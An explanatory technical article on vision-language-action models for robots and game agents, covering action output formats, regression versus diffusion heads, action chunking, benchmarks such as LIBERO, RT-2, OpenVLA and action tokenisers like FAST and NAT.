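# Vision-language-action models for robots and game agents: architecture families and the effects of putting actions in the same tokens as language

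## What a vision-language-action model is and how it can output an action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs low-level actions, such as a robot's next movements or the next key presses and mouse movements in a video game. Given a camera picture of a table and the words "put the spoon on the towel", a VLA produces the motor commands that make the robot's arm do it. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on a very large set of web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots or game players. They hope the knowledge from the web will carry over, so that nobody has to demonstrate every object and phrasing to the robot.

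Definitions of a vision-language-action model differ on whether the model must produce control commands itself. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh et al., 2025) requires that it generate them directly, and excludes models that only select from a set of ready-made skills. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai et al., 2025) counts any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and is built on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. This definition includes systems that write a plan or code for a lower-level controller to execute.

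### Policies, demonstrations and action formats

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next, and a VLA is a policy that also takes an instruction as input. Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image is close to the command the person gave at that moment.

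The control frequency is the number of commands per second. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) recorded demonstrations on a two-armed robot called ALOHA at 50 Hz (50 time steps per second), so a task of 8 to 14 seconds took 400 to 700 time steps.

Each command is a short list of numbers. A common format for a single arm has seven: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. ALOHA, which has two arms, takes fourteen: a target position for each arm's six joints and gripper. Roboticists call a particular body, with its own joints, sensors and action format, an embodiment. A list of numbers that lifts a cup on one embodiment may be meaningless on another. In a computer game, the command specifies which keys and mouse buttons are down during the time step and how far the mouse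 moves horizontally and vertically. Mouse travel, unlike a key press, can take many values, so it raises the same difficulties as a joint angle.

### How a vision-language model produces its output

A language model reads and writes tokens, the items of a finite vocabulary, most of them words or pieces of words. The network stores a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token and replaces each word of the instruction with the vectors of its tokens. A vision encoder divides each image into small patches and computes a vector for each patch. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a figure of a few hundred vectors per camera image. Engineers also call these patch vectors tokens, although in most designs they don't come from a finite vocabulary. The image and text vectors then pass as one sequence through a transformer, a network in which each position can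 use information from others. This pretrained vision-language model is the backbone of a VLA, and in open models it typically has between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

At the end of the sequence the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again for the next, a procedure known as autoregressive decoding. Training minimises

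$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(z_k \mid z_{<k},\, o,\, \ell),$$

where $z_k$ is the correct token at position $k$, $z_{<k}$ the tokens before it, $o$ the images and $\ell$ the instruction. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on the correct token.

Continuous movement does not fit this interface directly, because a joint angle can take any value in a range and the vocabulary has no entries for such values. A designer can divide the range into intervals and give each one a token, which is called binning, but then no command can be finer than the interval. The loss is also the same whether misplaced probability falls on the neighbouring interval or at the far end of the range. One second of movement on ALOHA is 50 commands of 14 numbers each, so if each number gets its own token, the model must decode 700 tokens one after another. Consecutive commands at that rate are nearly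 identical, so the network learns little from most of those tokens during training. The count of numbers per command and the control frequency also vary with the embodiment.

### A map of the possible outputs

Designers have dealt with the mismatch in six main ways:

- The backbone can emit action tokens, each standing for part of a movement or input command, which a procedure called an action tokeniser converts back into numbers.
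- The backbone can write the command as plain text, in ordinary digits.
- A regression head can read the backbone's internal state and output one predicted action directly.
- A diffusion or flow-matching head can start from random noise and move it, in a few steps, towards a plausible action.
- A planner can issue sub-tasks in words to a separate action model, which turns each of them into movement.
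- One model can predict future images jointly with the actions, which makes it a world action model.

An action head is an output network, separate from the backbone's own token output, that produces actions by regression, diffusion or flow matching. A system can combine these options. *Physical AI* describes several recent systems that learn from action tokens and then use a continuous head to move the robot. Terminology in the field is not fully settled. Zhong and colleagues use "action token" for anything a VLA produces on the way to a movement, including a sentence, a goal image or a line of code.

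### Two valid routes around an obstacle

The regression head is the simplest action head, and its well-known weakness is that it averages conflicting demonstrations. Suppose a gripper has to get past an obstacle and, given the same camera image, half the demonstrators steer 10 cm to the left and half steer 10 cm to the right. A network that minimises the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(o)-a\|^2$, where $\pi(o)$ is the predicted action and $a$ the demonstrated one, does best by predicting the mean, which sends the gripper straight into the obstacle. The squared error of going straight is always 100 cm², while the squared error of always steering left is 0 in half the cases and 400 cm² in the other half, or 200 cm² on average.

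Many regression heads use absolute error, which is lowest at the median of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are split evenly between the two routes, every value between them gives the same average error of 10 cm, so training still doesn't steer the prediction away from the obstacle. With an uneven split, the median falls on the more popular route and the robot gets through.

A policy that represents a whole distribution of actions can avoid the average by putting half its probability on left and half on right, then sampling one. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrated this in *Diffusion Policy* with Push-T, a task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block into place and can go around the block on either side. Their policy starts with a random sequence of actions and removes the noise step by step, and the starting noise helps determine which side it takes. They reported that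 the policy approached from left and right about equally often and kept to one side within a run. An earlier method that sampled each action separately failed to commit to a side.

However, it is doubtful how much this explains the success of diffusion and flow-matching heads. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow-based policies with regression policies on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both. The flow policies did better by more than 5% on only a few tasks, all of which demand high precision. When the researchers sampled many actions from a flow policy at the symmetrical position in Push-T, all of them went to the same side, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier picture of an even choice. They also replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had learned two separate routes, averaging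 should have sharply reduced its success rate, but the rate fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a harder tool-hanging task.

Pan and colleagues instead attribute flow policies' advantage on precise tasks to computing the answer in several steps, with supervision at each step and some noise during training. A two-step policy that had those properties but learned no distribution roughly matched the flow policies. One of their results leaves some room for the older explanation. Flow beat regression by 78% to 58% on the original human data, and its lead shrank to 72% to 64% after they re-recorded the demonstrations with a deterministic policy, which removed the variety in human behaviour.

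A diffusion head may also fail to learn every demonstrated route. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that, on tasks demonstrated in four different ways, the ordinary version dropped some of them altogether. A modified training procedure recovered all four, but success in rotating a QR code fell from 87% to 73%. A policy needs only one good route to score well on a benchmark, so the two-routes example is best taken as a warning about averaging and as weak evidence about which head will score higher.

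### Action chunks and open-loop execution

Most current VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy takes in a new image. This is open-loop execution, meaning the commands stay fixed even if the scene changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of chunk size on two simulated tasks, with both scripted and human demonstrations. On average, their policy succeeded in 1% of trials when it predicted one action at a time and 44% when it predicted chunks of 100 actions. Longer chunks did slightly worse. They attribute the improvement partly to a reduction in compounding errors. Each prediction is a little off, which puts the robot in a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next prediction is worse. A policy that decides once every 100 steps has far fewer chances to drift.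 Chunks also help with pauses. If a demonstrator stops for a moment, the images before and during the pause look the same, and a policy that predicts single steps can get stuck there permanently.

Executing a whole chunk before predicting again makes a robot slow to react. At 50 Hz, a chunk of 100 steps lasts two seconds, long enough for a cup to roll away. Chi and colleagues therefore have their policy execute only the first part of each predicted sequence before predicting again; executing eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. Zhao and colleagues instead have the policy predict a new chunk at every step and take a weighted average of all its predictions for the current moment. This makes the motion smoother, but the network has to run at every step, which takes a lot of computation when the backbone has several billion parameters. Reducing that computation is another reason to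 use chunks, since one run can produce many commands.

### Policies trained from scratch

The two systems behind these results came before most VLAs and did not use a pretrained vision-language model. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), from scratch for each task, which took about five hours on one consumer graphics card. It had about 80 million parameters and computed a chunk in roughly 0.01 seconds. After training on 50 demonstrations of each task, it slotted a battery into a remote control in 96% of trials and opened a ziploc bag in 88%. It threaded a velcro cable tie in only 20% of trials, even with 100 demonstrations.

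In its standard form, Diffusion Policy also used an image encoder that had not been pretrained. It succeeded in 95% of trials on a physical version of Push-T, compared with 20% for the best older method in the comparison. Ten rounds of noise removal took 0.1 seconds.

Neither system took a written instruction, and each new task required new demonstrations and a new training run. VLAs keep the chunks, and often the diffusion-style head, but replace the small image encoder with a pretrained backbone. This should make them better at recognising objects and understanding requests. However, *Physical AI* points out that knowledge from the web does not supply experience of contact and motion on an unfamiliar robot.

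Pretrained parts also need careful training. On one simulated task, Chi and colleagues got a 22% success rate with a transformer image encoder trained from scratch, 70% with a frozen pretrained one, and 98% when they gently fine-tuned the pretrained encoder on the robot data. The benefit of pretraining depends on the network, since a smaller convolutional encoder did about as well from scratch (94%) as with pretraining and fine-tuning (92%).

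### Benchmarks and what a success rate measures

Researchers compare VLAs mostly in simulation, most often on the LIBERO benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) built it to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, with 50 human demonstrations each. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: the spatial layout (LIBERO-Spatial), the object (LIBERO-Object) or the goal (LIBERO-Goal). The other 100 tasks mix these variations, and the ten longest form LIBERO-Long.

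*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) modifies those four ten-task suites by changing the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. *DIVA* (2026) gives the total as 10,030 variants, each run once. Under the official rules, a policy trains only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so the score measures how well it performs under conditions it did not train on.

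SimplerEnv, by contrast, is meant to predict how a policy would do on a physical robot. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) reproduces two widely used laboratory set-ups, Google's robot and a small arm called WidowX. According to *E-TTS* (2026), one test mode matches the look of the real scene and the other varies lighting, textures and distracting objects. RoboTwin simulates tasks for two-armed robots, and RoboCasa simulates household tasks in kitchens.

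All of these report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot reaches the goal. In LIBERO, a program checks a list of conditions, such as whether the drawer is open and the bowl is in it, and the trial succeeds once all of them hold. A success rate gives no credit for partial progress. ACT scored 20% on the cable tie task, even though the robot picked up the tie in 92% of trials and lost it mostly in the later stages. Samples on physical robots are also small. The battery result is based on 25 trials, so a single failure changes it by four percentage points. The score also covers only the goal conditions, so a trial in which the arm puts the spoon on the towel can count as a success even if the arm knocks over a glass on the way.

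## RT-2 and OpenVLA: motor commands as tokens in a language model's vocabulary

The most direct way to make a language model control a robot is to divide the range of each motor command into bins and train the model to output the bins' tokens as it outputs words. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, which started from vision-language models with billions of parameters. In 2024 a group led by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley released OpenVLA, a smaller model of the same kind, with its weights, code and training data. Treating actions as tokens came from two earlier systems, Gato and RT-1.

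### Gato and RT-1

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. Gato handled every kind of data as one flat sequence. Pieces of words became integers from 0 to 31,999. Button presses became integers from 0 to 1,023, which also stood for pieces of words, so their meaning depended on where they occurred. Joint torques and other continuous values went into 1,024 equal bins numbered 32,000 to 33,023. Gato learned by next-token prediction, but only text and actions counted towards the loss, so it did not learn to predict images or sensor readings.

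Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. However, training on text, images and actions in one sequence format did not guarantee that knowledge from text and images would help with control. Reed and colleagues pretrained a smaller version on text and images alone, then fine-tuned it on four new control tasks. Pretraining improved performance in a 3D navigation game with natural-looking images, made no difference in a pole swing-up task, and hurt performance on a simulated assembly task. It also did not help with Atari boxing, where a network without pretraining seemed to do best.

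*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) applied binning to a much larger set of real robot data, about 130,000 demonstrations collected with 13 robots in office kitchens over 17 months. RT-1 has only 35 million parameters. Three times a second it outputs eleven values: seven for the arm, three for the wheeled base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. Each value has 256 bins. RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on, and 76% of instructions that combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways.

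In one experiment, the researchers replaced the bins with a continuous output, a single bell curve over possible actions. Success fell from 97% to 68% on trained instructions and from 76% to 43% on new ones. They attribute the drop to the bins' ability to represent several valid actions at once. Pan and colleagues' findings on regression and flow policies are a reason for caution about that explanation, and a single bell curve is a weak baseline. Still, the result made bins look like a sensible choice for robots as well as games.

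### From a number to a token and back

Suppose a command can take any value from −1 to 1, and a designer divides this range into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. Each bin is 2/256 = 0.0078125 wide. The value 0.30 falls in bin

$$\left\lfloor \frac{0.30-(-1)}{0.0078125} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 166.4 \rfloor = 166.$$

To turn the bin back into a command, a program takes the bin's midpoint, −1 + 166.5 × 0.0078125 ≈ 0.301. The error here is less than 0.001, and it is always at most half a bin's width, or about 0.004.

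*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) writes each command as a string of eight integers, and gives "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255" as an example. The first integer belongs to a separate command for ending the task. The next three set how far the gripper moves along each of three axes, the following three set how it rotates, and the last sets how far it opens. If the range is symmetrical about zero, 128 means the arm barely moves along the first axis. In training, the instruction is phrased as a question about what the robot should do, and the string is the answer. After the robot carries out a command, the model receives a new camera image and answers the question again.

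Each bin also needs a token in the vocabulary, and how it gets one depends on the backbone. PaLI-X, one of the two used for RT-2, already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so bin 166 uses the token for "166". PaLM-E, the other, had no such tokens, so the researchers overwrote its 256 least-used ones. An overwritten token keeps its place in the vocabulary, but training gives it a new meaning. *OpenVLA* (2024) also overwrites tokens, because its language model, Llama 2, reserves only 100 places for new ones. It uses the last 256 entries in the vocabulary, which are also the rarest. When RT-2 receives a robot task, the decoding program can choose only action tokens, so the model cannot reply with a word the robot can't execute.

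RT-2 spreads its bins between the smallest and largest values in the data, so a few outliers can make every bin wider. If nearly all movements lie between −1 and 1 but a few faulty readings reach −10 and 10, each bin becomes ten times wider and only about 26 of the 256 cover ordinary movements. OpenVLA instead spreads its bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles, which leaves out such outliers.

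### One loss for web data and robot data

Training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. For one action token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct bin. If robots in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives the left and right bins a probability of one half each. Decoding then picks one of the two routes instead of averaging them.

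RT-2 and OpenVLA also decode the numbers of a command in order, so a later number can depend on an earlier one. For example, the model can choose a rotation that suits the leftward movement it has already chosen. It is unclear whether this helps in practice. RT-1 outputs all its values at once, and when Brohan and colleagues made it decode them in sequence, success on trained instructions fell from 97% to 85% and the network took more than twice as long to run. Sequential decoding also coordinates only the numbers within one command. A model that predicts single steps from single images, as OpenVLA does, chooses again at the next time step, with only the new image to keep it on the same route.

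The loss ignores the order of the bins, so the network has to learn from the data alone that neighbouring bins stand for similar movements. Suppose the correct bin is 166 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is 2.30 whether the remaining 0.9 is on bin 167, an error of 0.008 in the command, or on bin 20, an error of 1.14. A squared-error loss would penalise the larger error about 20,000 times more heavily.

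Brohan and colleagues accept this because a shared loss lets the same weights learn from both web data and robot demonstrations, without any new layers for actions. Once commands are tokens, a captioned photograph and a robot demonstration are the same kind of training example and can appear in the same batch. The researchers call this co-fine-tuning, a form of co-training. Robot data made up about half of the training mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. They hoped that the model would keep the concepts it had learned from the web and use them when choosing a movement. OpenVLA's developers add the practical benefits that existing software for training very large language models works with few changes and that robots benefit whenever somebody releases a better vision-language model.

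### What RT-2 gained from the web

The RT-2 experiments ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. RT-1 and RT-2 learned from the same robot demonstrations. More than 200 of the test tasks used instructions from the training data. About 280 more, mostly picking and placing, involved unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings. Other instructions relied on things absent from the robot data, such as "move apple to 3" (a symbol), "move banana near the sum of two plus one" (reasoning) and "move coke can to taylor swift" (recognising a person in a photograph).

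| Success rate | RT-1 (35 million parameters) | RT-2 with PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2 with PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Symbols | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognising people | 20% | 53% | 43% |

The large backbone made no difference on familiar instructions. It roughly doubled success in unfamiliar conditions, although both versions of RT-2 still failed in about two thirds of trials at an office desk, the hardest new setting. The largest gain was on symbol tasks, where the robot could already make the necessary movement and only needed to find the right place for the object. Some of the smaller differences are based on few trials. PaLM-E beat PaLI-X on arithmetic by 35% to 25%, but this is a difference of only two trials, since there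 were four instructions with five attempts at each. PaLM-E's original training had also included robot images, some of them similar to the test scenes, but no low-level actions.

RT-2 is hundreds of times larger than RT-1, but size alone doesn't explain the gain. A version with 5 billion parameters, trained from scratch, succeeded in only 9% of trials in unfamiliar conditions. The same network reached 42% when it started from web-trained weights and then learned from robot data alone, and 44% when web data stayed in the training mixture. With 55 billion parameters, keeping the web data raised success from 52% to 63%.

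Starting from web-trained weights therefore mattered far more than continuing to train on web data. Brohan and colleagues conclude that co-training improves generalisation at both model sizes, but the evidence for the smaller model is weak. That model gained two points overall because its score rose from 24% to 60% on the easier unfamiliar objects but fell from 50% to 29% on the harder backgrounds.

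Because words and commands share one output, RT-2 can write a plan before it moves. The researchers fine-tuned the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on examples that put a short plan before the action tokens. When someone asked for a drink, the model wrote that it would pick up a can of 7up and then produced the command. The researchers showed successful examples but did not measure how often the method worked.

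The web data did not teach the robot any new movements. Brohan and colleagues report that RT-2's physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data, though it learned to use them in new situations. It did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a separate test of pushing objects around a table, a smaller version found the right object but let a pen roll off the edge, since it had trained only on blocks. They believe RT-2 learned no new movements because the robot data had too little variety of skills, and suggest videos of people as one possible source of new ones.

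### OpenVLA and the comparison with RT-2-X

OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, produces actions the same way as RT-2 but uses a different backbone and different training data. It combines two vision encoders, SigLIP, which is good at recognising what is in an image, and DINOv2, which captures more spatial detail. Unlike RT-2, OpenVLA trained only on robot data. This data consisted of 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than 70 datasets from many robots. Training took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs and went through the data 27 times, whereas language models usually see their data once or twice.

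Variety in the robot data made a large difference. On eight tasks with the small WidowX arm, OpenVLA succeeded in 76% of trials, compared with 46% for a version trained on a single dataset from that type of arm. In early experiments, two models averaged 47% success with the vision encoder frozen and 80% with it fine-tuned, apparently because features good enough for describing a picture were not precise enough for controlling a gripper.

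The main comparison for OpenVLA was with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on 350,000 demonstrations from several robots. On the WidowX arm, OpenVLA scored 70.6% and RT-2-X scored 50.6% over 170 trials. On Google's robot, OpenVLA scored 85.0% and RT-2-X scored 78.3%, but with 60 trials each, that difference is within the margin of error.

OpenVLA's large lead over RT-2-X on the WidowX arm comes partly from cleaner data. Every demonstration in the original dataset for that arm began with a command of all zeros, and a model trained on it would often predict zeros and freeze. OpenVLA's developers removed these commands before training. They could not retrain RT-2-X, which is proprietary, so they had it always use its second most likely action, a workaround that Google's researchers had also used. This helped a great deal, but OpenVLA's developers think retraining on clean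 data would have helped more. The comparison shows that a much smaller open model could match or beat RT-2-X, but it can't separate the effects of the backbone, the amount of data and the cleaning.

RT-2-X kept a slight lead over OpenVLA, 15.5 points to 14.5 out of 40, on the WidowX tasks that depended most on web knowledge, such as recognising unfamiliar objects. OpenVLA's developers had expected this because RT-2-X had more web pretraining and kept web data in its training mixture. A one-point lead is very weak evidence that co-training on web and robot data helps, and the developers say they lacked the computing power to test this.

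Anyone can download OpenVLA. Adapting it to a new task takes 10 to 15 hours on a single data-centre processor, using a method that trains only 1.4% of the parameters. Zhong and colleagues note that many later projects have built on OpenVLA.

### The costs of one token per number

A command of seven numbers needs seven tokens, so one second of movement at 20 Hz takes 7 × 20 = 140 tokens, which the model has to decode one after another. OpenVLA runs at about 6 Hz on a fast consumer graphics card, or 42 tokens a second. The largest RT-2 model ran at 1 to 3 Hz and needed a cluster of Google's AI chips, which the robot reached over a network. The 5-billion-parameter RT-2 model ran at about 5 Hz. All of these are much slower than the ALOHA robot's 50 Hz.

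Slow decoding also makes the robot worse at its tasks. Storing OpenVLA's weights in a more compact 8-bit format slowed the model to 1.2 commands a second on the hardware tested, compared with 5 a second in the WidowX demonstrations, and success fell from 71% to 58%. When the robot finished each movement before the model predicted the next, which removes the effect of speed, the 8-bit model did as well as the original (74% and 70%), so the earlier drop came from the delay rather than from worse predictions.

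Resolution is a smaller problem for tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. If the bins cover movements of up to 5 cm in either direction, each is about 0.4 mm wide. More bins would give finer control but use more of the vocabulary and leave fewer training examples for each token. In the developers' tests on a new arm, Diffusion Policy still moved more smoothly and precisely than OpenVLA on narrow tasks. Under familiar conditions, it poured corn into a pot in every trial, while OpenVLA did so in half. The developers suggest that action chunks might close the gap, but OpenVLA uses one token per number, so longer chunks would require even more decoding. The tokenisers FAST and NAT address this by compressing a chunk into fewer tokens, while *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's token output with a small network that computes continuous actions.

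Training only on actions is a greater risk to a model's language ability than overwriting 256 rare tokens, which probably does little harm. OpenVLA computes its loss only on action tokens, so nothing in its robot training maintains the backbone's ability to describe an image or answer a question. RT-2 kept captions and questions in its training mixture to prevent this kind of forgetting, but this meant that a third to a half of the mixture contained no robot actions.

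## FAST and NAT: compressing movements into fewer tokens

OpenVLA's long token sequences are slow to decode, and Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues showed in *FAST* (2025) that they are also hard to learn from. Their tokeniser, FAST, compresses a chunk of movement with a fixed mathematical formula before turning it into tokens. NAT, a tokeniser from November 2026, uses a neural network for the compression and lets the robot start moving before the model has finished generating the chunk.

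### Why a model learns to copy the last token

Suppose a joint moves through a tenth of its range in one second, or about 26 of 256 bins. At 5 Hz, each command is about five bins away from the previous one. At 50 Hz, it is about half a bin away, so about half of the joint's tokens repeat the one before. A model can then reach a low loss by copying the previous token, without learning what in the image should make the arm move.

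Pertsch and colleagues reproduced this failure in a toy problem without a robot. A small transformer received four random points and had to output the smooth curve through them as binned values. They varied only the number of values sampled from the curve, from 25 to 800. The predictions were good at low sampling densities, but the error rose steeply with density, and eventually the model just repeated its first value. At higher densities, each token added less information to the ones before it, which left the model less to learn from, even though the curve itself was no harder to predict. The researchers point out that OpenVLA also did well on data recorded at low rates but struggled with DROID, a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations recorded at 15 Hz.

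### How FAST turns a chunk into tokens

FAST works on about one second of movement at a time. It relies on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. The transform rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and gives one coefficient for each wave. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so most of its coefficients are close to zero. The procedure has five steps:

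1. A program rescales each dimension of the command (one joint angle, for example) so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data fall on −1 and 1.
2. It applies the cosine transform to each dimension separately.
3. It multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, which turns most of them into zeros.
4. It writes the whole numbers in one line, starting with the slowest wave of every dimension, then the next slowest, and so on.
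5. Byte-pair encoding, a compression method that language models use for text, shortens the line. It repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring entries and gives that pair its own token, so a run of zeros can become a single token.

For $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ of one dimension, the coefficient of wave $k$ is

$$C_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi (2n+1)k}{2N}\right), \qquad s_0=\sqrt{1/N}, \quad s_k=\sqrt{2/N} \text{ for } k>0.$$

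For a joint that moves steadily through 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first coefficient depends only on the average and is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The second is −0.223, negative because the samples rise while the cosine falls. The third is 0 and the fourth is −0.016. Multiplying the coefficients by 10 and rounding gives 3, −2, 0, 0.

To decode, the program expands the tokens into whole numbers, divides them by 10 and adds up the waves. In the example this gives about 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28, so the largest error is 0.02. All of the error comes from the rounding in step 3. Multiplying by 100 instead would give the whole numbers 30, −22, 0 and −2 and decoded values within 0.004 of the originals, but fewer zeros would mean more tokens.

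The order in step 4 affects the policy because the model predicts the tokens from left to right. If the slow waves come first, the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before the details, and Pertsch and colleagues found that this made the robot's behaviour more stable. Byte-pair encoding is the only part that needs training data, and fitting it takes a few minutes. The standard vocabulary has 1,024 tokens, which replace the backbone's least-used ones, as in OpenVLA.

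### What FAST gained

The table gives the average number of tokens for one second of movement, at similar reconstruction accuracy.

| Data | Numbers per command | Control rate | Binning | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a T-shirt, two arms | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 |

FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm per second, almost regardless of the control rate. Policies with FAST learned to clear the table and fold the shirt, while policies with binned tokens made no progress on either task. Without byte-pair encoding, the FAST policies did worse but still beat the binned ones, so the cosine transform helps on its own.

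The researchers also released FAST+, a ready-made tokeniser trained on about one million one-second action chunks from many robots. Policies using FAST+ did about as well as policies using a tokeniser fitted to their own data. FAST+ also at least halved the number of tokens for robots outside its training data, including humanoids and dexterous hands, but the researchers did not train policies for those robots.

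π0 is a VLA that produces actions with a flow-matching head. On table clearing, a version that used FAST tokens instead reached high performance in a third of the training steps. When both versions were trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, the FAST version matched the original with a fifth of the computation. On data sets of less than 50 hours, the two performed about equally well.

On the robot, the FAST version took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the flow-matching head. The robot can't start a chunk until the model has produced its last token, because each cosine wave runs through the whole chunk. The researchers saw no harm from the delay on their tasks, where only the robot moved.

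### Learned tokenisers

A learned tokeniser replaces the cosine transform with a neural network. An encoder turns the chunk into a few vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite list called a codebook. In the notation of *ActionCodec* (2026), the token for vector $z_k$ is

$$c_k = \arg\min_j \|z_k - e_j\|_2,$$

where $e_j$ is entry $j$ of the codebook. A decoder turns the chosen entries back into movement. Training adjusts all three parts to bring the decoded chunk close to the original.

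A single codebook entry approximates a vector only coarsely. *FASTer* (2025) therefore uses residual quantisation, in which a second entry approximates the error left by the first, a third the error that still remains, and so on. *M2Tok* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts each vector into eight pieces and gives each piece its own codebook of 256 entries. Together the codebooks hold only 2,048 entries but can represent 256⁸ different vectors. With one shared codebook instead of eight, average success on 12 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin fell from 51% to 34%. However, splitting the vectors this way means that each one takes eight tokens.

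Tokenisers also differ in how they order their tokens. According to *ActionPiece* (2026), OAT arranges its tokens from coarse to fine using nested dropout, which often hides the end of the sequence during training so that the first tokens have to describe as much of the movement as they can. CATOK, from *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), gets a similar order from a flow-matching decoder. The decoder uses all the tokens at the start, when it sets the movement's overall shape, then loses access to them one by one from the front until only the last tokens remain for the final details. In a test of how predictable the tokens were, a small model's predictions became more certain along a CATOK sequence, but not along a FAST sequence.

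*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give action tokens a meaning that the backbone already represents. Its encoder is trained so that the vectors for a movement lie close to those a frozen vision-language model computes for the matching images and instruction. The first level of residual quantisation is meant to capture the purpose of the movement, and the deeper levels the details. The tokens are used only as a training signal for the backbone, and a flow-matching head moves the robot. In this role, X-Tokenizer did better than FAST on long tasks (69% against 61%) and on a test of visual understanding. It is less suited to controlling a robot directly. When *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it this way on LIBERO, it scored 89%, against 93% for FAST.

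*SA-VLA* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the decoder the robot's joint positions as well as the tokens, so the same token can stand for a larger or smaller movement depending on the arm's pose. This raised the success rate on RoboTwin from 51% to 56%.

### NAT's encoder, quantiser and decoder

*NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) arranges the tokens by time, so the first ones describe the start of the movement. Its Neural Action Tokenizer (NAT) takes chunks of 32 commands with seven numbers each. If a robot has more than seven numbers per command, NAT splits them into groups, usually one per arm, and tokenises each group separately.

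In the version for VLAs, the encoder compresses a chunk into four vectors, each covering eight commands. The quantiser uses finite scalar quantisation, which has no learned codebook. It squeezes each number in a vector into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels:

$$\mathrm{FSQ}(x)_j = \mathrm{round}\big(h_j \tanh(x_j+\beta_j) - o_j\big), \qquad h_j = \frac{\ell_j-1}{2}.$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the number of levels for number $j$. The offsets $\beta_j$ and $o_j$ are zero when $\ell_j$ is odd, and keep the number of levels at $\ell_j$ when it is even. With five levels, $h_j$ is 2, so an input of 0.6 becomes 2 × tanh(0.6) ≈ 1.07, which rounds to 1. Three numbers with five levels each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible codes, and the index of the code is the token.

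NAT applies this in four stages, each of which works on what the earlier stages missed. If $r_1$ is the encoder's output, stage $m$ computes

$$\hat q_m = W_{\text{out}}^{(m)}\,\mathrm{FSQ}\big(W_{\text{in}}^{(m)}\,\mathrm{Avg}_{p_m}(r_m)\big), \qquad r_{m+1} = r_m - \mathrm{Repeat}_{p_m}(\hat q_m).$$

$\mathrm{Avg}_{p_m}$ averages every $p_m$ neighbouring vectors, $\mathrm{Repeat}_{p_m}$ copies the result back to each of them, and the $W$ matrices are learned. The first stage averages pairs of vectors, so it produces two tokens for the four vectors. The other three stages produce four tokens each, for a total of 14.

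In an experiment on LIBERO-Long with a related version, success rose from 13% with one stage to 56% with two and 76% with four. Eight stages brought no further gain.

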